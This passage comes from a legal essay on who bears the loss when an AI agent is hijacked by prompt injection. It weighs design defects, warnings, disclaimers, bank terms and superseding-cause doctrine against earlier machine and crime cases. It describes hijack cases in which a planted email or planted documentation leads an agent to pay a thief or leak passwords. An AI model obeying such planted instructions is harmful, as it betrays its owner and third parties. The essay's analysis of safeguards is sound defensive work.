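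In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label showing a worker thrown into the air by an exploding tyre, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court followed comment l and upheld a verdict against the maker because competitors already used a safer design. An owner who ignored a warning before their assistant was hijacked could rely on *Martinez* if rival assistants already asked for confirmation before paying new accounts.

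The rule also helps makers, because an adequate warning will normally be enough when no reasonable design would remove a danger. A maker that has already limited payments, added a sensible confirmation gate and chosen a resistant model may only be able to warn users about the remaining hijacks.

### Published warnings and advertising

OpenAI advises users of its Atlas browser agent to avoid broad requests. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic also warns in Claude Code's documentation that a sandbox "does not eliminate risk", and that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read.

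The advertising has a different emphasis. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* features an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and does not want to "click approve all the time", though he still reviews each action when the work affects other teams. When Anthropic announced its sandbox in October 2025, it wrote that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated" and could not affect the user's overall security. A jury could compare that sentence with the later documentation and hold Anthropic to what it wrote in the announcement, much as the Supreme Court of California held the makers of the Golfing Gizmo to the words on the box.

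Users also have to be able to act on a warning, and they can't act on one that merely mentions hidden instructions. They could follow one that said "Keep no more than a month's bills in the account this agent can use." But the maker could often have built such a precaution in as a default limit, and under comment l it should then have done so. Warnings are most useful when the right precaution depends on facts that only the user knows, such as whether the inbox holds clients' confidential papers or how large a loss the business could survive.

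They do nothing for the accounting firm's client, who never sees the assistant or its documentation.

### Disclaimers

In 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth, and ten days after delivery the steering failed while his wife, Helen, was driving. The small print on the purchase form limited the remedy to replacing defective parts. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce that limit. It stressed that buyers could not bargain over the terms and that the major carmakers all used the same ones. Section 18 of the Third Restatement states the general rule that no disclaimer or waiver bars or reduces a valid product liability claim for harm to people from a new product.

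Section 18 does not extend that protection to lost money. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, makes the same distinction. It presumes that a clause excluding compensation for injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, but does not presume this of a clause excluding compensation for commercial losses.

In *Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Other customers had encountered the same bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced a licence that limited the construction company's remedy to the price of the software. If the mail assistant costs $20 a month and its terms cap liability at a year's fees, an owner who lost $88,000 might recover $240.

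A business buyer can sometimes avoid such a clause. A court may refuse to enforce it because of how the maker presented it, or because the maker committed fraud. A general "as is" clause does not easily cancel a specific promise elsewhere in the contract that the assistant acts only on its owner's instructions. Promises made only in advertisements are harder to rely on if the contract has a clause making it the whole agreement.

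### The case for leaving it to contract

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, wants contracts to play a larger role in deciding who bears a loss. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he notes that courts threw out disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century, but that disclaimers still largely protect software. He doubts that this protection will last for AI, and asks whether a user should bear a loss from something as hard to foresee as a prompt injection.

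Ball proposes that AI systems acting for each side negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The maker would charge for the risk it took on. It might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover and offer a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, and makers would have to disclose how their models perform in tests. In return, makers would be shielded from tort claims. Ball argues that customers would do better with a guaranteed payment than in a tort system where only the luckiest claimants win large sums. He does not think his proposal would suit catastrophes.

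This would be a real improvement for the mail assistant's owner, who in most states now has no tort claim for stolen money and may recover $240 under the contract. It would also let the firm that adds forty suppliers a week buy a riskier product than the firm that adds two a year.

The main objection, made in a reader's comment below the essay, is that the hardest question concerns a careless developer and an injured third party who have no contract with each other. The accounting firm's client is such a third party. Ball would have the contracts include compensation for third parties, but the client has no part in negotiating it, and both parties to the contract save money by keeping it low. A legislature could require a decent minimum, but it would then be deciding what a stranger's loss is worth, as tort law already does, and the contract would only determine who pays.

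### What the banks' terms change

In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. Under new terms that followed on October 27, a customer who lets in an outside AI anyway accepts all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something the customer did not intend, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. Citi's new terms leave customers with the loss even if someone hacks the AI tool. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the stock-trading company Robinhood makes its users assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". But Robinhood also gives them a separate account, firm spending limits and an off switch.

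Wells Fargo announced in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that from November 24 it may treat requests sent through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by any person they had authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend".

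The terms at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo apply only as far as the law allows. Regulation E, a federal rule, usually limits a consumer's loss from a lost or stolen card to $50 if the consumer reports it within two business days. But Colliander notes that a transfer by someone the customer gave access to does not count as unauthorised unless the customer has already told the bank to stop allowing that person's transfers. No court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent is such a person. Regulation E also protects only consumers' accounts, so the mail assistant's owner, who banks as a business, could not use it.

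The company that made the agent is not a party to these clauses, so none of them protects it. They make a claim against that company more valuable to the owner, who may not get the money back from the bank. They may also give the company a defence, since an owner who let the agent log in against the bank's rules was arguably careless with the account.

### When the user was careless too

In most states a claimant's own carelessness reduces the award. California applied this rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), so a claimant there who was 67% at fault still recovers 33% of the loss. Many other states award nothing to claimants whose share of the fault is above a limit of around half. Florida adopted such a limit in 2023, so a driver with McGee's share of the fault who sued there today over his own injuries would recover nothing.

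Under the Second Restatement, a buyer whose only carelessness was failing to discover a defect, or to guard against the possibility of one, kept the whole claim, while a buyer who knew of the danger and unreasonably went ahead lost it. The Third Restatement lets courts divide responsibility in both cases, but a comment to section 17 adds that buyers generally have no reason to expect or guard against a defect in a new product.

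An owner who approved a vague request to "finish processing your mail" should therefore lose little or nothing. An owner who relied on a stranger's email and approved an $88,000 transfer to an account labeled as new on the screen would probably bear a large share of the loss. If that owner were 40% at fault, they would recover $52,800, assuming the law covered the loss at all.

Many owners will fall between these two, having clicked "yes" on a clear request because it was the sixtieth that day. The maker can argue that the screen showed the necessary information. The owner can cite Anthropic's experiment, in which more than 86% of professional testers approved a dangerous command. A common mistake can still be careless, but the maker has a weak case for putting most of the loss on the owner if it could predict that the owner would approve the sixtieth request and could have asked only twice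 a day.

Switching the gate off looks worse for the owner because it is a deliberate choice, but it is also common. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests bypassed. One command for this has "dangerously" in its name, so a programmer who types it would struggle to claim they didn't know it was risky. A small-business owner who ticked "don't ask again" to get rid of a pop-up knew much less about the risk. Courts have long faced a similar problem with workers who remove the guards from machines, as the next section explains.

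A maker can limit how much protection users remove at once. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any user-written rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The mail assistant's maker could similarly apply "don't ask again" to one supplier and still ask about the next. If the maker instead treated that click as permission to pay anyone, the owner could argue that the setting itself is a design defect.

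The accounting firm's client didn't approve anything or switch anything off, so the firm's carelessness does not count as the client's own. It may still affect how much the client collects from the maker. In some states the client could recover the whole loss from either company. In a state with Florida's rule, the maker would owe only its own share, as Tesla owes only its 33% of the compensation, and the client would have to pursue the firm separately for the rest.

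## How courts treated general-purpose machines and tools

Most of the arguments the mail assistant's maker could raise about its design are older than software. Makers of presses, loaders and grinders argued that the buyer should add the guard, that anyone could see the danger, and that a guard would spoil some of the machine's uses. Others argued that the buyer had declined the guard or removed it. Most of the injured people were workers, who sued the maker because workers' compensation law generally bars them from suing their employers. Like them, the accounting firm's client suffered a loss from a product that a business chose, but the client can also sue the firm.

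### Machines sold without a guard

In June 1966 John Bexiga Jr., a high-school junior who worked nights at a New Jersey factory, was feeding metal discs by hand into a ten-ton punch press. Each time he pressed a foot pedal, the ram came down and punched two holes. He had done this about 270 times in 40 minutes when he saw a disc out of place and reached back to fix it. His foot was already on the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand.

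In *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp* (1972), Bexiga was injured when he pressed a press's foot pedal while his hand was under the ram. The press had no guard except one over its flywheel. His expert proposed two devices already known in the industry, a gate across the opening and a pair of start buttons so far apart that the operator needed both hands to press them. Havir, the manufacturer, relied on a trade custom that left buyers to add safety devices to small presses, but the expert testified that they "almost never" did. The lower courts dismissed the claim, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent it back for a new trial. It held that a manufacturer must fit a safety device where it feasibly can, because nothing else ensures that every machine will have one. The court also refused to let Bexiga's own lapse defeat his claim, since the devices would have prevented exactly this kind of accident.

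A maker that sells the mail assistant with no confirmation gate could argue, as Havir did, that buyers can add their own safeguards, since businesses can set up payment limits and second signatures with their banks. *Bexiga* is a good answer to that argument, at least if few small firms set them up.

The expert also conceded that a gate would have to come off to punch holes in a four-foot pipe, whereas the buttons suited all of the press's normal uses. A fixed supplier list has the same weakness as the gate, because a firm that keeps taking on new suppliers can't work with it. Asking the owner before the first payment to any new account is more like the buttons, because it suits nearly every customer who pays bills. The maker therefore can't easily argue that only the customer knows which safeguard it needs.

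In January 1969, Paul Micallef was running a 150-foot-long printing press when he noticed a speck on a spinning plate. He knew the danger, but he tried to remove the speck by holding a piece of plastic lightly against the plate, and the rollers pulled in the plastic and his hand. Printers did this job with the press running because a stopped press took at least three hours to resume printing. The maker's engineers had watched them do it. An engineer testified that at least three types of guard would have protected Micallef without getting in the way of the job. Two of them had been available for over 30 years.

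Under an older New York rule, a maker had no duty to protect users from an obvious danger. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, abandoned that rule in *Micallef v. Miehle Co* (1976) and ordered a new trial. It held that makers must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks in any intended or reasonably foreseeable use. A jury may still consider how obvious the danger was, but only in deciding whether the user was careful enough.

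In New York, the mail assistant's maker could not defeat a design claim just by proving that everybody now knows about prompt injection. *Micallef* also matters because the maker had seen operators keep its press running when stopping it for three hours would have been safer. The maker of a hosted agent can see far more of how people use its product than Miehle's engineers did. If it knows from its records that most owners let the assistant work through the mail overnight, it can hardly defend the design by assuming that they read every email first, even though that would be safer.

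### A guard that has to come off for some jobs

Cipriano Shears was driving a Caterpillar front-end loader in a Texas warehouse, where blowing dust limited visibility to a few feet. Another loader hit his from behind and pinned him between the seat and the console. Caterpillar had sold the loader with a steel frame around the driver's seat, and both sides agreed that the frame would have prevented his injuries. His employer had removed it to use the loader in the low space between ships' decks. Federal safety rules allowed this. The employer's staff testified that if the frame had not been removable, they would have cut it off with a torch.

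A jury awarded Shears $5 million. His expert had argued that the frame should be permanent or the loader unable to run without it. When Caterpillar replied that some customers worked in low spaces, the expert suggested selling loaders in different sizes for different jobs.

In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court ordered that Shears recover nothing. Justice Gonzalez wrote that Shears had offered no evidence of a safer loader that could do all the same jobs. He compared this to a motorcycle, which would be safer with two more wheels and a cab but would no longer be a motorcycle. He also noted that the expert had not explained how customers would pay for several single-purpose machines.

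Suppose a company's coding agent follows an instruction planted in some documentation and sends the company's passwords to a thief. The claimant's expert proposes a permanent sandbox with no network access. The maker replies that programmers need the network to install other people's code and to test their own. On that evidence, *Shears* favours the maker.

A stronger proposal would be a sandbox that opens for one approved action and then closes again. Removing Caterpillar's frame took a crane and up to half an hour, so an employer that took it off for work on the ships had a reason to leave it off in the warehouse. Software can restore the protection as soon as the risky step is over. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code already works roughly this way. A claimant who proposes something similar is offering a safer design that still does all the jobs, which Shears's expert could not do.

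Splitting work between products is also much cheaper in software. A shipping company would have had to buy a second loader, but a programmer can spend little extra to run one agent that reads the internet and another that holds the passwords. A jury should take into account the convenience the programmer loses by using two agents.

*Shears* helps a maker less if its agent's sandbox is off when the customer installs it, because Caterpillar's loader came with the frame on.

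### An option the buyer turned down

In 1988 a bus company on Long Island bought ten new school buses. The maker offered an alarm that would sound whenever a driver reversed. The company's president, Kevin Clifford, who had worked there for more than 30 years, decided against it. The buses would be parked in a residential neighbourhood where people were already complaining about noise, and he testified that the alarm "screams". Instead, he told his drivers to be careful and sound the horn when reversing. One of them reversed into another driver, Concetta Scarangella, and severely injured her.

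Scarangella argued that every school bus needs the alarm because the driver has a large blind spot when reversing. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that she could not put that claim to a jury. The same court set out its test again in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019). A product is not defective for lacking an optional safety feature if all of these are true:

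1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the feature is available.
2. In some normal circumstances of use, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the feature in the way it plans to use the product.

The reasoning is that such a buyer can judge the risk better than the maker can.

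Suppose a wholesaler buys the mail assistant, and its IT department declines the confirmation gate because the firm pays dozens of new accounts a day. The maker has to show that the department knew what it was declining, and a line in a list of settings may not be enough. In a 2021 New York court decision, the buyer of a truck testified that he "didn't know" a back-up alarm was available, which was enough to leave the issue open. The second condition is easier for the maker to meet if some customers normally connect the assistant to an account that holds only a few hundred dollars.

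The third condition is probably the hardest for the maker to meet. Clifford knew his yard, his neighbours and his drivers, so he could decide without the bus maker's help that the noise was not worth it. The wholesaler knows its suppliers and the size of its payments, but it doesn't know how often a planted instruction succeeds. The maker has those figures, if anyone does. A maker that wants to leave the decision to its customers therefore ought to give them its attack success rates, including those over many attempts. It should probably also tell them when a new version changes the risk.

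When a business declines a safeguard, its client has no say in the decision. Elias Fasolas also had no say when he rented a small Bobcat loader for two days. A tree slid into the open cab and killed him. The rental company could have added a clear, tough plastic door for $800 to $1,000 to the loader, which cost about $22,000. An expert for his estate argued that any machine sold for rental needs every available safety device because nobody knows who will use it. A jury awarded $1 million.

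The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial on the maker's liability. It refused to exclude rental companies from the *Scarangella* rule, partly because a rental company can control who gets the machine and has to pay if a customer is hurt. It left open whether this rental company had met the rule's three conditions. The loader took up to 150 attachments, and the court thought the expert's theory would require every machine to carry the safety equipment for all of them. Judge Rivera, dissenting, would have held the maker liable because Fasolas was the person best placed to weigh the risk, but the evidence did not show that he had the information to do so.

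An accounting firm that declined the gate resembles the rental company, because it chooses which clients' money the assistant handles and has to answer to them if the money disappears. The majority's reasoning would let the maker use the *Scarangella* rule against the client, provided the firm understood the risk. But Judge Rivera's objection is stronger here, because the client may not know that the firm uses an agent, whereas Fasolas could see that the cab had no door.

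These are New York rules. HunterMaclean's *The Risks & Benefits of Offering Optional Safety Devices* reports that courts elsewhere have no uniform approach to optional safety devices, though most weigh risk against utility. Mausler's *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses* suggests that a 2009 decision may have changed New York's own law on optional equipment and knowledgeable buyers.

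### A guard that someone removed

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at a New York plastics factory for about three weeks when his hand went through a hole in a moulding machine's safety gate and was crushed. The gate was wired so that the mould could not close while the gate was open. His employer had cut the hole, about 6 by 14 inches, to let through a continuous nylon cord onto which it wanted to mould beads.

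Staff at Reed-Prentice, the maker, had seen holes in the factory's older machines before the company sold this one. The company had written to complain about the holes but refused to change its design. An expert described two changes that would have let the factory mould its beads safely. One would have cost $200 and the other $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000.

The New York Court of Appeals still ruled for the maker in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). It held that a maker is not liable when someone substantially alters a safe product by destroying a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The majority feared that any other rule would make manufacturers pay for every injury involving their products. Judge Fuchsberg dissented, arguing that the maker was negligent because it sold the machine knowing that its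 customer could not use it without cutting the hole.

If the mail assistant's owner, tired of approval requests, installs a script that answers "yes" to all of them, *Robinson* protects the maker, at least against a design claim in New York. It gives much less protection if the owner used a switch that the maker provided. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, a roll of paper fell on the head of a worker whose forklift was missing its overhead guard. In 1985 the New York Appellate Division, an intermediate court, contrasted the missing guard with the hole in Robinson's gate. The hole had permanently destroyed the gate's usefulness, and nobody could say it was for versatility or easier cleaning. The Court of Appeals later cited *Lopez* as authority for an exception to *Robinson*. If a maker purposely builds a product so that people can use it without a safety feature, a person injured after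 the feature is removed may recover.

An "approve everything" setting fits that exception well. The claimant would still have to show that the setting made the design unreasonably dangerous, but the maker could not defeat the claim just by blaming the owner for using it. The exception is hard to meet without evidence that the maker intended the product to be used without its safeguard. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a claim that failed because there was no evidence that the maker meant its grinder to run without the guard.

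Some programmers have a good reason to turn approvals off, such as when the agent runs on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value. Hobart, which made potato grinders, once faced a similar demand. According to the First Circuit's *Plante v. Hobart Corporation* (1985), the company used to sell a grinder without the normal guard, but only to customers who certified that they had received other guards and would install them. After Hobart stopped making that version, a food company bypassed the safety switch on a standard grinder by welding down its button, and the grinder mangled a worker's hand. The jury found Hobart's design acceptable, and the court agreed that Hobart was not liable. An agent's maker could adapt Hobart's older practice by unlocking unattended mode only after the software has checked that the agent has no payment tools or passwords. Such a check, which Hobart had no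 way to make, is better than a signed promise.

A gate may also be so badly designed that people turn it off. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), a farm machine's owner had removed a plastic shield that was damaged beyond repair after years of use, and the exposed driveline then caught and dragged Jessica Bowers. The New York Appellate Digest explains that the removal did not automatically protect the maker, because there was evidence that the shield itself was defective. A claimant might argue that a gate that interrupts its user sixty times a day is similarly defective. But that user would be turning off the gate because it was annoying, not because it was damaged, and Robinson's employer also removed part of a guard because it was in the way. A New York court could easily find *Robinson* the closer case.

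Even when a design claim fails because someone removed the guard, the maker may have had a duty to tell users about the guard. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had recently immigrated to the United States, had worked in a supermarket's meat department for a week when a grinder caught his hand. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999) reports that the maker had riveted on a guard, which stayed in place for more than 30 years until the supermarket removed it a few weeks before the accident. The grinder had no label telling users to operate it only with the guard.

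In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that *Robinson* does not always bar a claim for failure to warn. The federal Second Circuit then had to decide whether such a claim could succeed when everyone knows that meat grinders are dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), Judge Calabresi reasoned that a warning can do more than point out a danger. A driver who can see that a road is steep does not need a sign saying so, but may still benefit from one that points to a flatter road. Likewise, a worker may know that a grinder is dangerous without knowing that it should have a guard or that he may ask for one. The court upheld the verdict, although the jury had put only 5% of the liability on Hobart and 95% on the supermarket. A second jury put a third of the fault on Liriano himself.

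Bowbeer and Killoran, one of whom was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, call this an unfortunate expansion of the law. They point out that Liriano could not read English, so a label might not have helped him.

An agent can carry out Calabresi's idea better than a grinder can. If an employer turns off approvals for the whole office, the assistant can tell each employee, in that employee's own language, that approvals are off and how to request them. Hobart had no practical way of knowing that a supermarket had broken the rivets on one old machine, but a company that hosts an agent can see which customers have turned approvals off. *Robinson* measures the maker's duty at the time the product leaves the maker's control, but a hosted agent arguably stays under that control.

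### A safety device the industry had not adopted

The guards discussed so far were already familiar when the machines were sold, but the safeguard proposed in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011) was new. Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a small Ryobi table saw while working on a floor. He argued that the saw should have had flesh detection, a system that senses when skin touches the blade and stops it within milliseconds. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, testified that he had offered it to saw makers, including Ryobi. The major manufacturers had not adopted it, but Gass's own company, SawStop, was selling saws with it.

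Ryobi's side argued that the system would make a light, cheap saw heavier and more expensive, and that Osorio was really challenging a whole category of saws. The First Circuit, applying Massachusetts law, upheld a $1.5 million verdict for Osorio. It held that he had proposed a specific alternative design, and that the jury could weigh its extra cost and weight against the injuries it would prevent. This approach is more favorable to claimants than the one in *Shears*, where the loader's usefulness for many jobs defeated the claim regardless of how a jury might weigh the trade-off.

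Suppose a competitor of the mail assistant's maker has for a year separated the model that reads emails from the tools that make payments, and the maker knew this but decided not to do the same. Under *Micallef*, the claimant may show that competitors used the missing device, and a jury may also consider what tests the maker ran and whether it kept up with recent science. Under *Osorio*, a claimant can win even if most of the industry made the same decision as the defendant. The Chamber of Commerce objects to this kind of duty in the Tesla appeal.

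The court in *Osorio* only upheld one jury's decision, and another jury could have decided that a cheap saw was worth the risk. A jury might decide the same about a $20 assistant if the competitor's version cost $100. The mail assistant's maker would have less of an excuse if it needed only a published design and a few days of programming.

### Hidden instructions and thieves who adapt

People who use machines can usually see the danger, and several of the claims described here failed at least partly for that reason. The Texas Supreme Court held that Caterpillar did not have to warn Shears, because anyone looking at a loader's open cab would understand that nothing protected the driver from behind. The court in *Plante* made the same point about a running grinder. These rulings are a weak defence for the maker of an agent, because an owner who looks through the overnight mail sees five ordinary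 emails and no sign of danger. *Micallef* is a better guide. The court there gave up the obvious-danger rule partly because it thought many products had become too complicated for their users to judge.

Machines also differ from agents because no attacker is looking for ways past their guards. A grinder guard that works today will work next year unless it wears out or someone removes it. The court in *Robinson* could say that the accident would have been impossible with the gate intact, but no agent's maker can say that about a confirmation gate. Shears also had a concession that the missing protection would certainly have prevented the harm. A claimant in an agent case will seldom get one, because the thief might have written a different email to get past the protection.

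For the same reason, a safeguard on a competitor's agent is harder to assess than a saw brake. Skin has the same electrical properties whichever saw it touches, so a brake that works in tests will probably work in a workshop. An agent's safeguard may have a good record only because few attackers have tried to beat it.

Turning a protection off is also more dangerous when attackers are looking for products without it. The hole in the moulding machine's gate endangered only people who worked beside it, and only when a hand went the wrong way. A thief who emails thousands of firms will find the ones that have disabled approvals. Those firms may have gone a year without trouble and concluded that they didn't need approvals. Clifford could learn something about reversing buses from 30 years of watching drivers do it, but a firm can learn little from a year without trouble about an attack that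 nobody has tried yet.

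## How courts treated products that criminals exploit

A thief stole the owner's $88,000, and the company that made the mail assistant will argue that the theft, not the design of its product, caused the loss. Lawyers call an event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability a superseding cause. Makers of guns and fertiliser have mostly won lawsuits over criminals' misuse of their products, but Boeing, Kia and Hyundai could not get similar claims dismissed at the start.

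### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

Under section 448 of the Second Restatement, if a careless person merely gives someone else an opportunity to commit a crime, the crime is a superseding cause, which relieves the careless person of liability. This rule favours the maker of a product, but it doesn't apply if the careless person realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity was likely to arise and that someone might take it. Under section 449, if conduct is negligent because a third person is likely to act in a certain way, the negligent person stays liable when the third person does so, even if the act is a crime. For example, a locksmith who fits a useless lock doesn't escape liability because a burglar then breaks in.

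The Third Restatement has a simpler rule in section 34 of its volume on physical and emotional harm, which is separate from its products volume. When someone else's independent act also causes the harm, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful.

Under either version, much depends on why the mail assistant is defective. If it is defective because a stranger's email can make it send money, theft is the risk that makes the design defective, so a theft does not break the chain of causation. If its only defect were a tendency to pay genuine bills twice, and a supplier's clerk pocketed the second payment, the maker could argue more plausibly that the clerk's dishonesty had nothing to do with the defect. In an ordinary hijack case, a claimant who proves that the design was defective has also proved most of what is needed to defeat the superseding-cause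 defence.

### Sharing the loss with an unknown thief

A maker that loses on causation will ask the jury to put most of the fault on the thief. Suppose the jury assigns 70% to the thief and 30% to the maker. If each wrongdoer owes only its own share, the owner recovers $26,400 of the $88,000 from the maker and will probably never see the other $61,600. If the maker is jointly liable, it owes the owner the whole $88,000 and has to pursue the thief for his share.

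States differ on how much of the damages a maker owes when a criminal exploits its product. In California, defendants remain jointly liable for a claimant's financial losses, so the maker would usually owe the full amount. In many cases, Ohio now lets juries divide damages among those at fault, including people the claimant has not sued. Florida generally limits each defendant to its own share, but in a 1997 case about a man shot in a store's car park, its Supreme Court refused to let a negligent defendant reduce its share by blaming a deliberate wrongdoer. The legislature changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but the change does not mention manufacturers.

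Under the Third Restatement's volume on dividing liability, a defendant that is liable for failing to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing is also liable for the wrongdoer's share of the damages. Jurors will naturally blame a thief more than a careless company, so without this rule a victim would recover least when the missing safeguard was meant to stop thieves. The same reasoning applies well to a missing confirmation gate. The maker can fairly object that it would pay far more than its own fault justifies, and a court troubled by this may be more reluctant to hold it liable at all.

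### Guns and fertiliser

On July 1, 1993, Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people in an office tower at 101 California Street in San Francisco, then killed himself. Two of his guns were TEC-9 pistols made by Navegar, a Miami company. Survivors and relatives sued Navegar, arguing that selling such a weapon to the public was negligent.

In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled for the company under section 1714.4 of the state's Civil Code, which barred claims that a gun was defective because its danger when fired outweighed its benefits. The claimants had tried to avoid the statute by suing for negligence. FindLaw's *California Supreme Court Turns Back Gun Foes in Merrill v. Navegar* reports that the majority regarded this as a design-defect claim "in disguise", since every shooting victim could make the same argument. The claimants had also given up any claim about Navegar's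 advertising because there was little evidence that Ferri had seen it.

*Merrill* gives little support to the mail assistant's maker because the court relied on a statute about guns, not on a general rule that crimes break the chain of causation, and California repealed that statute the following year.

Congress then protected gun companies nationwide with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against makers and dealers over criminal misuse of their guns. The law has an exception for defective designs, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, it treats that act as the only legal cause of the harm. A similar rule would help makers of AI agents, but Congress has not passed one.

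The fertiliser cases are better precedents for the maker because the courts did decide them on causation. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the company they said had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing there, arguing that the makers could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate. Two federal appeals courts ruled for the makers, holding that companies selling a lawful and useful fertiliser did not have to anticipate that criminals would mix it with other ingredients and blow up a building.

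The court in *Gaines-Tabb* also stressed that few people could find the right ingredients for such a bomb, mix them properly and set it off, so the company had no reason to expect the crime. A planted instruction is much easier to produce. Anybody can write an email, and the person who sent the Grok-linked agents their coded message needed only an account on X.

### Cockpit doors

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people injured at the Pentagon and relatives of people who died on two of the hijacked planes sued Boeing, arguing that it had designed cockpit doors too weak to keep hijackers out. Boeing asked the court to dismiss the claims. Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the Southern District of New York mostly refused in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003).

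Boeing argued that the terrorists' crimes had broken the chain of causation. Hellerstein answered that Boeing should have foreseen that a plane could crash if intruders took over the cockpit. Nobody had previously combined a hijacking with a suicide attack, but hijackings and suicide bombings had both happened often enough. Under Virginia law, which governed the Pentagon crash, Boeing needed to foresee only that some injury would probably result, not exactly how it would happen.

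The judge contrasted an older Virginia case, *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Patterson* (1963). In that case, a six-year-old boy secretly threw a railway switch while a train was standing across it, derailing several cars. The railway had used that type of switch for more than forty years, and nobody had tampered with this one before. The judge also distinguished the fertiliser cases, because the makers could not reasonably have foreseen what the bombers would do.

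Boeing also argued that under Pennsylvania law a product need only be safe for its intended users, and that terrorists were not the intended users of its doors. Hellerstein replied that the intended users were the pilots and passengers, who wanted the door to stay shut. On Boeing's theory, no maker of a door and lock could ever be liable for a break-in. The mail assistant's maker could make the same argument about the thief, and the answer would be the same, because the intended user is the owner, who wanted strangers kept away from the bank account.

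The ruling did not establish that the doors were defective. Boeing cited a 2002 statement by the Federal Aviation Administration that cockpit doors had been meant mainly to give pilots privacy, and Hellerstein left open the possibility that a door designed for privacy might be reasonable. He also dismissed the strict liability claims over the Pentagon crash, because Virginia does not allow them. The families later settled their lawsuits without a trial on the doors.

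### Kias and Hyundais

Between 2011 and 2021, Kia and Hyundai made millions of cars without engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key. Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025) cites a report that in 2015, 26% of the cars the two companies sold in the United States had immobilisers, compared with 96% of other makers' cars. An immobiliser cost about $170. In a car without one, a thief could break open the ignition and turn the switch with a USB cable. Teenagers posted videos showing how, and thefts spread across the country.

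The Sixth Circuit's *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc.* (2025) concerned two victims who did not own the stolen cars. A 15-year-old fleeing the police in a stolen Kia hit and killed Matthew Moshi. A 16-year-old in a stolen Hyundai severely injured Donald Strench. A federal trial court in Ohio dismissed the claims because Ohio does not hold a driver who leaves the key in the car liable for a thief's bad driving.

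The appeals court revived the design-defect claims by two votes to one. It reasoned that the older cases asked what an ordinary car owner could foresee, whereas Ohio requires a manufacturer to be an expert in its own product. A jury could find that an expert would have known about the risk of thieves causing accidents. When the federal government adopted its anti-theft standard in 1968, it cited evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars were involved in accidents. Ohio's highest court had refused to use similar statistics against a car owner, but a manufacturer is expected to know them.

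Judge Murphy dissented. He thought a federal court should not expand Ohio law before Ohio's own courts did, and that the older decisions rested on policy as well as foreseeability. He also found three different tests for intervening acts in the state's cases. One test, which concerns the third party's state of mind, can relieve the defendant of liability if a "conscious and responsible" person could have eliminated the hazard. An agent's maker would prefer that test to section 449 because a thief is conscious and responsible.

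The ruling is close to what a hijack claimant needs. Moshi and Strench, like the accounting firm's client, had neither bought nor used the product, and Ohio's product liability statute let them sue the maker over a crime it did not commit. But they suffered physical injuries, so the court had no reason to consider the economic loss rule. The judges also ruled without a trial and assumed, as Hellerstein had, that the allegations were true.

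The mail assistant's owner might win a claim that Moshi and Strench lost. Under Ohio law, a product is also defective if it does not match an express statement by its maker. The court dismissed their claim because they alleged only a general message that the cars were safe. An advertisement that an assistant "acts only on your instructions" is much more specific, so it might support the claim if the owner relied on it.

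Cities also sued to recover what they had spent responding to thefts and crashes. In an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit let negligence claims by cities in Ohio and Wisconsin continue. Judge Bade dissented because she believed the federal anti-theft standard overrode the cities' claims, since it was meant to let carmakers choose their own anti-theft devices. An agent's maker could not easily use that defence without a comparable federal standard on prompt injection. The Central District of California, which is handling the combined litigation, has since issued a tentative order that would end the Ohio cities' negligence claims.

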